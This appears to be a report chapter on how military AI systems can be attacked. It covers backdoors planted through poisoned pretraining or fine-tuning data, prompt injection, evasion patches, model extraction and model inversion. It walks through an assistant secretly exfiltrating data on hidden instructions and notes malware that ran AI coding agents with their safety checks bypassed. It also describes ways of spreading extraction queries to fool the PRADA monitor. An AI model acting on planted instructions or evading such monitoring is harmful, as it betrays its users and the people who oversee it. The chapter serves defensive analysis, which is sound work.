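In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested an attack closer to what an enemy would want. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's address. The attacker could change that program at any time, so the backdoor would stay useful for years.

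The team compared two triggers. One was a string of odd characters that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on one company's computers. A military equivalent would be a folder named after a unit or a weapons programme. The target's own staff would set off the backdoor while working, and the name would hardly ever appear anywhere else.

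With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, these are the shares of test requests on which the finished agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries:

| Parameters | File-path trigger | Odd-character trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The agents never issued the command during a standard set of ordinary tasks. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the poisoning.

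This attack needed many more than 250 documents, since a share of 0.1% meant roughly 500,000. At the rate Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker relying on comments would have to try nearly 400 million pages. A state could publish its own websites instead, but that would still be a big operation. In a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, the odd-character trigger worked on 1.4% of requests. Hu and colleagues didn't test the much stronger file-path trigger with so few, so the minimum for a useful attack remains unknown.

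It is also unclear what happens in bigger models. Success rose with size in this experiment, but 4 billion parameters is small by current standards. Graf and colleagues saw the opposite trend when they planted a mild preference for one company over another. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning shifted the preference by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning, while smaller models kept more. Perhaps a rule tied to a rare trigger lasts better because clean training data contains nothing that contradicts it.

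Subtle bias lasts better when the attacker poisons the fine-tuning data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told one model to love the United Kingdom and to give short answers to everyday requests. They then deleted every answer with a detectable reference to the country. The remaining answers looked like ordinary short replies, such as "A software intermediary." Other models trained on them still became much more likely to name the United Kingdom as their favourite country. The method worked on GPT-4.1, a large commercial model, and it worked with other subjects, including Ronald Reagan and Catholicism.

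The researchers tried 11 ways of cleaning the data, including random deletion as a comparison. They even gave another AI model a full description of the attack and asked it to remove suspicious answers, and had every answer paraphrased. None of the methods reliably removed the bias. Unlike the attack in the 250-document study, however, this one depended on the percentage of data that was poisoned, and in most of the tests all of it was. The attack would therefore suit a contractor who supplies the whole dataset, but not a stranger on the web.

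### Fine-tuning on military data

Armed forces often fine-tune a general model on their own reports or drone footage. The data may come from a secure archive, but the enemy has had some influence on it, since the enemy chose what the cameras would see of its trucks. In principle, an enemy could subvert the model without making any label in the dataset wrong, by painting a conspicuous mark on its trucks for a year, letting the other side train a model that relies on the mark, and removing it when war begins.

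Fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove a backdoor from the original model either. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) lists attacks in which a backdoor in downloaded weights persists through the user's own training. In other attacks, the backdoor emerges only after that training, so the army could test the download, find nothing wrong, and then unknowingly activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model.

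The survey also describes poisoned weights that make a model leak information about the data it is later fine-tuned on. An outsider who can query the fine-tuned model may then be able to tell whether a particular record was in that data. If the records are intelligence reports, that could reveal what the army knows.

### Stored weights and model files

Developers store a model's weights between stages, often under the control of different teams. The Coalition for Secure AI's industry guidance, *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), gives the example of an insider who exploits badly set permissions to alter a stored model that many applications then use. An insider could also change the proportions of each kind of text used in training, without altering the text itself. If the share from forums were raised from 5% to 20%, any poisoned forum text would make up four times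 as large a share of the training text.

Loading some model files can compromise the computer. Pickle, a common format in the Python programming language, stores an object's data along with instructions for rebuilding it, and the computer follows those instructions when it loads the file. An attacker can add instructions that install malware, so that the user loses control of the machine before even using the model. The malicious models found on Hugging Face in early 2024 worked this way, and according to Smith and Ingram, people were still finding new ones there a year later.

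Safer file formats hold only numbers, and newer software can refuse to run embedded code. Neither measure protects against poisoned weights, and the protection against embedded code is incomplete. Smith and Ingram describe a "downgrade attack" on Keras, a popular toolkit, in which the attacker supplies a file in an older format. To remain compatible, Keras loads the file with old, vulnerable code, even if the user has installed the latest version.

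### Vendor updates

An update can compromise software that passed a careful first inspection. An enemy who gets into the vendor's release system can send the customer a tampered version through a channel the customer already trusts. Smith and Ingram report that TensorFlow, another widely used toolkit, had configuration mistakes in its public release process that would have let an attacker publish malicious versions. The developers have since dealt with many of these mistakes.

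An update from an honest vendor can also be poisoned, because the vendor may have trained the new model on newer web data that an attacker had tampered with. If the army holds the model's weights, it can keep using the old version until it has tested the new one. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the army sees only the answers and may not know that anything has changed.

### The supplier as a possible threat

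The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. Many of these models, including Alibaba's Qwen family, come from Chinese companies. An army can run such a model on a closed network, where the supplier can't read the questions or change the weights. But a backdoor doesn't need a connection to its maker. The enemy only has to get the trigger into something the model will process, such as a photograph or an intercepted message.

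In all the poisoning experiments above, the researchers did the poisoning. The results therefore show that a supplier could hide a backdoor, but they are not evidence that any Chinese company has done so. A ban on foreign models would remove one possible source of backdoors, but American developers also train on the public web, where a foreign state can publish what it likes. A contractor might also build a product on a foreign model and sell it under its own name, so the army would need provenance records to enforce the ban.

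The Pentagon's most prominent action against an AI supplier was against an American company, Anthropic, which had signed a $200 million contract with it in July 2025. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the later appeals court opinion, describes what followed. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", which conflicted with Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. He gave the company until 27 February to agree, and it refused the day before. On 3 March he formally determined that Anthropic's model, Claude, posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

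Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that the label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. In Anthropic's case, the stated worry was the company's own limits on the use of its product. According to the appeals court's majority, the department feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national-security functions that the department considered authorised and necessary. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes this passage and mentions no past tampering.

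The fear is technically plausible. A company that trains a model can train it to refuse certain tasks, and a customer might not find out until it needed those tasks done. Every company that supplies the Pentagon with models could do this, so the dispute was about whether Anthropic's conduct made it a special risk.

The Pentagon used two separate legal powers to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, with different results. In August, a federal judge in California ruled against the Pentagon on one of them. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge saw no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation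 by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that continued use of Claude was a risk covered by a 2018 procurement law.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he denied it the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Unless the court overturns the September ruling, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

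## How can an AI assistant or agent be hijacked through what it reads?

Even if a model has sound weights and an honest supplier, an enemy can take it over by planting text where the model will read it, such as in an e-mail, a web page or a captured document. This attack, called prompt injection, requires no access to the model, its training data or the network it runs on.

### Why a model acts on text it should only process

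A language model receives instructions and documents together, in one sequence of tokens called the prompt. It predicts the next token from the whole sequence, adds that token to the end, and repeats.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (David C, 2025), a blog post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the system to approve the CV for interview, and the model may do so. A database can keep instructions separate from data, but a model receives both in a single sequence, so David C thinks there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection.

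Developers label the parts of a prompt with special markers that show which text came from the owner, the user or a tool, and they train the model to give tool output the least authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models go by these labels. They put each passage of ordinary web text under five different labels in turn, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity which label a passage had. Because the passages were identical under every label, the probe could learn only the effect of the labels.

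Next, the team applied the probe to a conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, the probe gave passages of the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% when the team removed all the labels and 85% when they labelled the entire conversation as the user's text, so how a passage sounded mattered far more inside the model than its label did.

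The model's confusion about the source of planted text predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out secret data, planted text succeeded 2% of the time when the model's internal activity showed the least confusion and 70% when it showed the most. In another test, rewording planted text so that it kept its argument but no longer imitated a trusted source reduced the success rate from 61% to 10%.

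The tested models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Plain planted commands already worked at most 2% of the time on all but one of those tested. But Ye and colleagues argue that models resist mainly by recognising attacks they have seen in training, which doesn't help much against new attacks.

Even a 2% success rate is useful to an enemy who can try often. If attempts were independent, 100 planted documents would give an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87). The main risk to the enemy is that a failed attempt may alert someone.

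### Borrowed permissions

If a model has no tools, a successful injection can only change what it writes. An agent can also act, usually with its user's permissions. Security engineers have long called a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority a "confused deputy". David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, and advises owners to assume that an attacker who can inject text has direct access to every tool the model can use. Staff can then estimate the damage from a list of tools and permissions, without guessing how an enemy will word the attack.

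Giving an agent more tools also exposes it to more outside text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent may process dozens of tool results in one task, and an attacker might control any of them. It also notes that an agent cannot be hijacked into sending email if it has no tool for doing so.

Attackers can also reach an agent through the connectors between it and its tools. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking them to databases and other software through small servers. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point write in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026) that an attacker who controls one of these servers can alter the data passing through it and so influence every agent that uses it. They call prompt injection "the foremost unsolved problem in frontier model security".

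### A staff assistant summarises a hostile document

Suppose a logistics officer is emailed a twelve-page offer from a haulage company and asks an AI assistant to summarise it. The assistant can search the officer's mail and shared files and open web pages. An enemy intelligence service wrote the offer and hid a few sentences in it, in white text on a white background.

1. Software converts the offer to plain text for the model. The colours disappear, so the hidden sentences now look like all the others.
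2. The model processes the officer's request and the offer together. The hidden sentences ask for the dates and places of coming fuel deliveries, and the model treats this as part of the job.
3. The model's output calls for a file search. The software runs it with the officer's permissions and adds three matching files to the prompt.
4. The model's output then calls for a web page on the enemy's server, with the delivery details written into the page's address. The server records the address.
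5. The model writes a good summary of the offer. The officer reads it and moves on.

The assistant can reach everything the officer can, which is probably far more than it needs to summarise one letter. A spy with the officer's password would have to work out where the delivery plans were, but the assistant does the searching for the enemy, who doesn't need to know any file names.

A damaging leak can be very small. A military grid reference with a date and time takes about 25 characters, too few to set off an alarm for large transfers.

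The logs show that the officer opened an attachment and that the assistant searched some files and opened a web page. The officer's account had permission to do all of this. The best clue is the unfamiliar web address, but an assistant that searches the web visits many unfamiliar addresses. If the assistant runs on a vendor's servers, the request for the page may come from those servers, in which case the army's network logs won't contain it.

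An owner who stores the full prompt can find the hidden sentences later if someone checks it. David C suggests logging the model's full input and output and watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right. Watching for failed calls works less well with commercial assistants, because an enemy may be able to buy the same product and practise on it privately.

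### The same attack on an isolated network

Some military networks have no connection to the outside. Suppose soldiers capture a laptop and an analyst copies a document from it to such a network. The analyst then asks the assistant there for a summary. The virus scanner finds nothing, because the document contains no program. The first three steps go as before, but in step four the network has no route to the enemy's server.

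Isolation also keeps the enemy from seeing what happened and trying again. This seriously hinders ordinary malware, whose author has to anticipate what the network looks like. It matters less with a language model, because the enemy can state a goal in ordinary words in the planted text and leave the model to work out the details.

The enemy can still corrupt the summary. It could use the hidden text to instruct the model to leave out a minefield, or to describe a unit as withdrawn when it is waiting in a forest. If the assistant can edit files, it might change or delete some. It might also copy a secret paragraph into a report that staff later release to an ally through an approved route. If it copies the hidden text into a file that other assistants search, those assistants may follow the instructions too.

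| Harm | Connected network | Isolated network |
|---|---|---|
| Data goes straight to the enemy | Possible | Blocked |
| The enemy sees the result and adjusts the attack | Possible | Blocked, unless the result gets out another way |
| Secrets end up in a file with more readers | Possible if the assistant can write files | The same |
| The summary is false or incomplete | Possible | The same |
| Files change or disappear | Possible if the assistant can edit files | The same |

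Isolation therefore mostly protects confidentiality. As the Pentagon puts frontier models on its secret networks, an analyst believing a wrong summary may be a greater danger there than a leak.

### Documented cases

The best-known cases involve Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's mail and files. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that became known in February 2024. A malicious e-mail could make Copilot search the user's inbox and write what it found into a link in characters the user couldn't see. The data was sent out only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

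In 2025 the security company Aim Security found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that an attacker could exploit without the user clicking anything. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an e-mail caused Copilot to retrieve other data from the company and encode it in a request that the attacker could observe. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no attacks on customers.

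Both attacks began with an e-mail that the model treated as instructions, and they used different methods to get the data out. Microsoft could block each method once it knew about it, but blocking the first did not prevent the second attack.

A similar attack, ShadowLeak, worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and writes reports, when a user had connected it to Gmail. Researchers reported it in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. The attack sent data out from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and company equipment might have recorded nothing, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes. This too was a demonstration, with no known victims.

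On 26 August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a free tool for building software, which stayed online for just over five hours, as Kurmi (2025) of the security company StepSecurity reported. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) reports that developers were downloading Nx 4.6 million times a week. The malware stole passwords and access keys from developers. It also looked for AI coding tools on their machines, including Claude Code and Google's Gemini, and ran them with settings that bypassed their safety checks, so that they would search the disk for sensitive files (Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package*).

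Two days later, an attacker began using stolen keys to make victims' private code public (*Malicious Nx Packages Used in Two Waves of Supply Chain Attack*). One tally, on the personal site that published *The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025), is 2,180 compromised accounts and 7,200 exposed code repositories.

In this case, malware already running on the developer's computer gave the AI tools their instructions directly, not through text hidden in a document. The malware still gained the tools' permissions, and using them probably saved its makers from writing their own search program. Armed forces face the same risk wherever their developers or contractors keep a coding agent on a machine with valuable files.

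In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days, and *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) attributes all four to one shared flaw. In August, *Grok chat history leak* (Adversa AI, 2026) described an attack that extracted users' full chat histories without the user clicking anything. Adversa sells protection for agents, so it has an interest in such findings, and the government version of Grok on GenAI.mil may be set up differently. The same month, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection.

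Around the start of December, a developer found that Alibaba Cloud was sending instructions to his AI agent. Khandelwal (2026) reports in *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* that ordinary requests through the company's official command-line tool returned a block of English text instead of an answer. The text asked the agent for the computer's login name and internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's own instructions and permitted tools. The agent's instructions and list of permitted tools would be especially useful to anyone planning to hijack it later.

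The developer checked that the replies carried a valid security certificate for Alibaba's servers, which suggests that nobody had tampered with his copy of the tool. Alibaba then confirmed that it had sent them, called them a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and promised to stop. It said a high rate of requests had triggered the text, but the developer could trigger it with a single request. There is no sign that any agent handed over the data. Still, a certificate shows only who sent a reply, so an agent that trusts everything from an approved supplier can receive planted instructions from that supplier.

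All of these cases involve civilian systems. An armed force that found a similar attack on its own network would have good reasons to keep it secret, so the public cases are weak evidence of how often armed forces are attacked this way.

### False material in public sources

An enemy can also mislead an assistant without giving it any instructions. An assistant that searches the web bases its answer on a few retrieved passages that match the question. If the enemy has published false pages that match the question well, the answer may be false too. A filter for hidden commands will find none, and the model is working as its makers intended.

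This differs from poisoning training data, which affects only models later trained on that data. A false page can affect any assistant that uses a search engine as soon as that engine lists the page, and the attack stops working once the page is gone.

The attack is probably easiest on obscure subjects. Suppose a planner asks whether a bridge in a remote border district can carry a 60-tonne tank, and only two accurate web pages discuss that bridge. If an enemy adds ten pages that give a false load limit, and the software retrieves five passages, at least three of the five will be false, however many accurate pages the web contains on other bridges.

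States already publish huge amounts of false material. Amyn Jan, former Chief AI Architect at the Department of War, and Mitzi Perdue write in an opinion piece for CEPA, a US think tank on European policy, that one Russian network published more than six million articles in a year, or about one every five seconds. They fear that AI systems will treat a claim as proven because it is repeated. They imagine officials in Washington watching an AI system confirm, from faked reports and videos, that an enemy has broken a ceasefire.

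The ceasefire is invented, and the figure of six million articles doesn't show how many of them any assistant retrieved or whether they changed its answers. But the worry about repetition is reasonable, because five articles from one propaganda office can look like five independent sources, and a busy officer who reads only the assistant's answer has little chance of noticing. Isolating the network doesn't protect against this if staff regularly copy web material onto it.

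### Offensive agents have to read the enemy's text

A staff assistant could in principle refuse documents from strangers, but an agent that breaks into enemy networks has to read the web pages, file names, settings and error messages on the target's machines to find its way. The target's owner can write anything in them.

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning, 2025) describes a test in which a hacking agent examined a web server the researchers had prepared. The server's page contained instructions that looked like evidence of a security flaw, which the agent was looking for. Although the agent's software had marked the page as data, in under 20 seconds the agent was ready to run a command that would have given the server's owner control of the agent's own computer. The researchers stopped it before it ran the command.

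All 14 versions of the attack worked on unprotected agents, but none worked after the researchers added several layers of defence. However, they tested only one family of agents, made by the company where Mayoral-Vilches works, and used only attacks that the defence's designers knew about.

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) proposed a way for defenders to hijack attacking AI agents. Its system, Mantis, sets up decoy services containing planted text that a human operator wouldn't see. The text can waste an agent's time or lead it to compromise its owner's machine. But *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to resist such text. It also notes that one hacking agent correctly identified publicly available decoys 97% of the time when its instructions listed the telltale signs, compared with 19% without the list.

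The US cyber strategy, as quoted by Just Security, promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for both defence and disruption. TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions* reported in August 2026 that the Army's AI agents were doing specialised cyber work under human supervision. A newer Army Cyber Command project, ECHOTRIBBLE, would give agents much more freedom.

According to The Next Web's *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (2026), a public page about ECHOTRIBBLE says the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", including on isolated networks. In an example on the Army's slides, the tool starts on one laptop, searches the network for more machines and produces a tailored copy of itself for each type. Biddle obtained a question-and-answer document for vendors that describes the project as "primarily focused" on offensive missions (*The Army Wants to Sic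 AI Agents on Its Enemies*, 2026). Citing Biddle's reporting, Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026) adds that the agents would send little back to the Army and delete themselves when finished.

The project is at an early stage. Companies submitted 65 proposals, and on 8 October 2026 the Army and its partner, the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, chose one from a company they haven't named, with a contract still to follow. The June slides planned a prototype for about 23 November, some six months after work was due to start, so that date has probably slipped. Pearl (2026), in *Documents Reveal Military Plan for Agentic AI That Hacks U.S. Adversaries*, wrote in October that it was not at all clear whether the Army had any such tool yet.

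The critics Biddle quotes mostly fear that the agents will do damage on their own. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, called the idea "incredibly dangerous" given how current AI is known to fail. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, asked whether an agent pursuing its target might take down an American water utility because the enemy had been operating from there. William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, said that current public models lack the knowledge of the world that a soldier uses to recognize when an action is a bad idea. These are predictions, based partly on how other agents have behaved. Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions about safeguards.

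An enemy might also hijack the agents through what they read. None of these warnings covers that risk, which is inferred from the agents' design and applies only if they use language models, as most current agents do. An agent on an enemy laptop would be reading the enemy's text with almost nobody watching. If it sends little back, its operators might not find out that instructions planted in that text had changed its behavior, and any copies it made might carry the same instructions.

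An enemy would gain much more by hijacking an agent that carries a target list, working attack tools or passwords for Army servers than by hijacking one with a single narrow task and no connection to its home network.

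## What can an enemy do with sensors, queries or captured equipment?

A model that only recognises vehicles doesn't follow instructions, so planted text is of little use against it. But its camera points at the enemy, who can choose what to show it. The enemy may also be able to send the model queries or capture the drone that carries it.

### How a small change fools a sound model

An evasion attack changes a model's input but not its weights. The decision boundary is the set of inputs that score exactly at the threshold between two answers. The attacker wants to move a picture across this boundary while changing the picture as little as possible.

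Suppose a very simple model multiplies the brightness of each of 250,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.002 or −0.002. It adds up the results and answers "truck" if the total is above zero. One truck scores 3. An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every other pixel by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by only 0.00002, but they all push the same way:

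250,000 × 0.002 × 0.01 = 5

The score drops from 3 to −2 and the model no longer classifies the image as a truck, though a person would hardly see a difference. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.01, so ordinary camera noise is harmless. Real networks are more complicated than a sum, but an attacker with the weights can still calculate which way to change each pixel, change them all slightly, and repeat.

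The early attacks changed every pixel of a digital image. RAND considers this impractical outside the laboratory, since an enemy probably can't add noise directly to a distant sensor. Researchers soon put the changes on objects instead. In 2017 two teams showed that this worked on models nobody had poisoned. One designed a colourful sticker that fooled image classifiers, and the other got a model to misread a stop sign by sticking black and white strips on it.

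A printed pattern has to keep fooling the detector as the camera moves. At a distance its details merge into a few pixels, a slanted view squashes it, and evening light changes its colours. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) took the usual approach of adjusting a pattern to lower the detector's score across many simulated sizes, rotations and lighting conditions. They also penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce.

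In simulation, strips laid around a car worked best and cut the detector's score by 85.5%. Outdoors, however, a panel on the roof worked best, probably because it stayed in view, and cut the score to between 20% and 34% of its normal level.

### Tests on vehicles

In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) wrapped a full-size Peugeot 307 in film printed with adversarial camouflage. They photographed the car outdoors with and without the film, from the ground and from a rooftop, and ran the photos through several detectors. The table shows the share of vehicles each detector missed, first without the camouflage and then with it.

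| Detector | Simulation | Scale model | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.8% → 59.5% | 31.6% → 19.8% | 3.9% → 17.0% |
| YOLOv8 | 29.2% → 63.2% | 39.7% → 47.3% | 4.7% → 10.5% |
| RT-DETR | 13.1% → 63.3% | 32.8% → 62.8% | 0% → 2.5% |

At dusk, YOLOv5 missed the camouflaged car only 7.6% of the time, perhaps because the camera no longer picked up the fine detail. Two other detectors missed the car slightly less often with the pattern than without it, probably because the two sets of photographs were taken a week apart.

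The test was somewhat unfair to the attacker because the team had designed the pattern against an older detector and for a different car, and stretching it to fit the Peugeot lost some detail. The view from above may also be worse for the defender, since the roof carries the pattern and hides the wheels. In drone photographs, detectors labelled the car a snowboard, a bottle and a mobile phone, but there were only 26 of these photographs, and Di and colleagues give no miss rate for them.

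Much of the other evidence comes from scale models. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66% to 73% using film on a factory-made 1:18 model. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports 100%, but only for a few pictures of 18-centimetre models, taken in near-darkness with the camouflage projected onto them. RT-DETR missed the camouflaged miniature 63% of the time and the camouflaged Peugeot 2.5% of the time, so tabletop results are a poor guide to results on the road.

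The Chinese Academy of Military Science has worked on a cheaper approach. *CDUPatch* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a printed foam board, 1.2 metres square, placed on a car's roof to fool visible and infrared cameras together. Dark colours absorb more sunlight than pale ones, so the printed pattern also shows up in infrared as warm and cool patches. On one public set of drone images, patterns designed against the detector being tested hid 57.5% to 70.4% of the vehicles it had previously found. The range fell to 45.2% to 57.4% for patterns designed against a different detector.

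When drones filmed it in the field, the infrared pattern worked at 10 to 100 metres and from every side, as long as the camera's angle to the board stayed below about 50 or 60 degrees. These ranges don't show how often it succeeded or failed. A reconnaissance drone a kilometre away is well outside them, and the pattern presumably fades at night. Armed forces should learn more from the Pentagon's SABER programme, which runs exercises with vehicles and drones, than from tests on a parked car.

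### Heat, sound and an umbrella

Heat spreads, and *AdvDyn* (2026) notes that this blurs the sharp edges an infrared attack pattern needs and makes the pattern drift. The paper proposes surfaces whose heat radiation can be changed with an electric current. According to *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), earlier infrared attacks used light bulbs or heating films, which need a power supply, and later ones used insulating material, which needs no power.

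Clothing patterned to hide soldiers on foot from AI detectors works at short ranges. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), patterned clothing quickly lost its effect beyond 8 metres. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) reports that its clothing evaded combined visible and thermal detectors from all sides, at distances up to 20 metres.

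An enemy can also attack the software that keeps a drone's camera on a target. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) did this with a printed umbrella. Many drones follow a person by drawing a box around them in the camera image and flying so that the box stays the same size. If the person walks away, the box shrinks and the drone flies closer. The umbrella's pattern makes the tracking model draw its box around a small part of the umbrella, so the drone approaches although nobody has moved. If the box is half its proper width, the drone flies in to about half its normal following distance.

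When the researchers knew the tracking model, they could always bring the drone within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, although for safety a person carried the drone instead of flying it. They also flew three consumer drones whose software they hadn't seen, ten times each. One came within net range in six flights but never hit the umbrella. The other two, which follow people from about 2 metres, crashed in six and eight flights. Six out of ten flights is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. Only one umbrella design fooled all three drones.

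*Banshee* (2026) describes an attack that uses sound to disturb the gimbal, the motorised mount that steadies a drone's camera. In flight, the attack made an industrial drone's tracker switch to a different target in 60% of attempts, and the attacker again needed no knowledge of the software. Extra sensors or training on altered images might help against some of these attacks, but even a well-trained model gets bad pictures from a shaking camera.

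### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker who doesn't have a model's weights can sometimes build a substitute by querying it. Suppose a model classifies a vehicle as a truck if it is longer than a secret length, somewhere between 2 and 12 metres. The attacker asks about a 7-metre vehicle, which rules out half the range, and keeps halving what is left. After ten queries, the attacker knows the length to within a centimetre.

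Real models have far more complicated boundaries, so model extraction takes many more queries. The attacker collects the answers and trains a new model to imitate them. The copy needn't be perfect, because patterns that fool one model often fool a similar one. The attacker can test evasion attacks on the copy in private and use only the best against the original.

Defenders try to spot the queries. A well-known method, PRADA, measures the gaps between each client's successive queries and raises an alarm if they don't follow the distribution expected of an ordinary user. This assumes the attacker is a single client. In *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the attacker uses more than one. Most of the team work for the German arm of Thales, a defence company, and they presented the study at a NATO-linked conference in May.

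The target was a small model that reads handwritten digits, and the attack needed 2,500 queries. In the distributed version, 400 simulated clients took turns and sent six or seven queries each, fewer than the 50 PRADA needed from a client before it could assess that client.

| Set-up | Malicious queries flagged | Flagged queries that were malicious |
|---|---|---|
| One attacking client | 46.2% | 100% |
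| 400 clients, judged separately | 0% | None |
| 400 clients, judged together | 83.1% | 100% |
| Judged together, with 99% harmless queries mixed in | 99.3% | 1.0% |

The attackers could have kept every client below 50 queries with 52 clients instead of 400. Pooling all the clients' queries exposed the attack again, until the attackers mixed in harmless queries to hide it. In the last row, 1% of the queries were malicious and 1% of the alarms were right, so PRADA's alarms were no more accurate than if it had flagged every query. A force that acted on those alarms would lock out its own users.

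The mixing means that attackers have to send about 250,000 queries to get 2,500 useful answers. Schwarzer and colleagues also measured only whether PRADA detected the attack, not how good the stolen copy was, and a digit reader is very different from a military model. Getting 52 accounts on a closed military network would also be hard. The result matters more for commercial models that armed forces also use, because an enemy can open accounts on them like anyone else.

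### Recovering the training data

Model inversion tries to recover information about the examples a model learned from. The attacker starts with a random image and changes it step by step until the model classifies it with high confidence as, say, a tank. A second model, which generates images, keeps the result looking like a picture. The result may show what the training photographs had in common, though it is usually not a copy of one. Even learning that the other side's model has a category for a secret launcher would be useful to an intelligence service.

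Judging how much such images reveal is difficult, because people disagree about what they see in them. Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, automated the job in a project sponsored by the US Military Academy at West Point. Their software reconstructs images from a model and takes four measurements:

- Quality loss is how often an independently trained model recognises the reconstructed images correctly.
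- Feature loss is how often an AI-written description of an image points to the right category.
- Label loss is how often an AI system picks the right category from the image itself.
- Model-stealing loss is how well a substitute model, trained partly on the reconstructions, performs on the original training data.

The average gives a risk score, which counts as low below 55% and high above 65%. With everyday pictures of ten kinds of object, the risk clearly depended on the model's design. VGG16, an older design, was rated high risk and ResNet50 low. Making 100 reconstructions for each category revealed no more than making ten.

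The team then tested a VGG16 model that sorts military vehicles into five categories, such as tanks and self-propelled artillery. It scored 40.9%, or 46.0% when the team tuned its tools on the model's training data, which a real attacker wouldn't have. Both scores count as low risk.

Neither average means much. In the first test, quality loss was 100%, but the other three measurements were 15%, 26% and 23%, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five categories. Shumaker and colleagues doubt the quality figure because their method keeps images that the target model classifies correctly, whether or not they look like anything. The attack therefore recovered very little. The researchers think the score was low partly because the target model was right only 70% of the time, so a more accurate military model might leak more.

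### What a captured drone adds

An army can limit queries to a model on its own server, but not to one on a computer the enemy has captured. If the enemy can read the weights from a crashed drone, it can calculate evasion patterns directly, test millions of them, and run inversion attacks for as long as it likes. In the West Point project, one kind of inversion took 12 to 48 hours on two graphics processors of a type released in 2016. None of this uses the owner's network, so methods like PRADA can't detect it.

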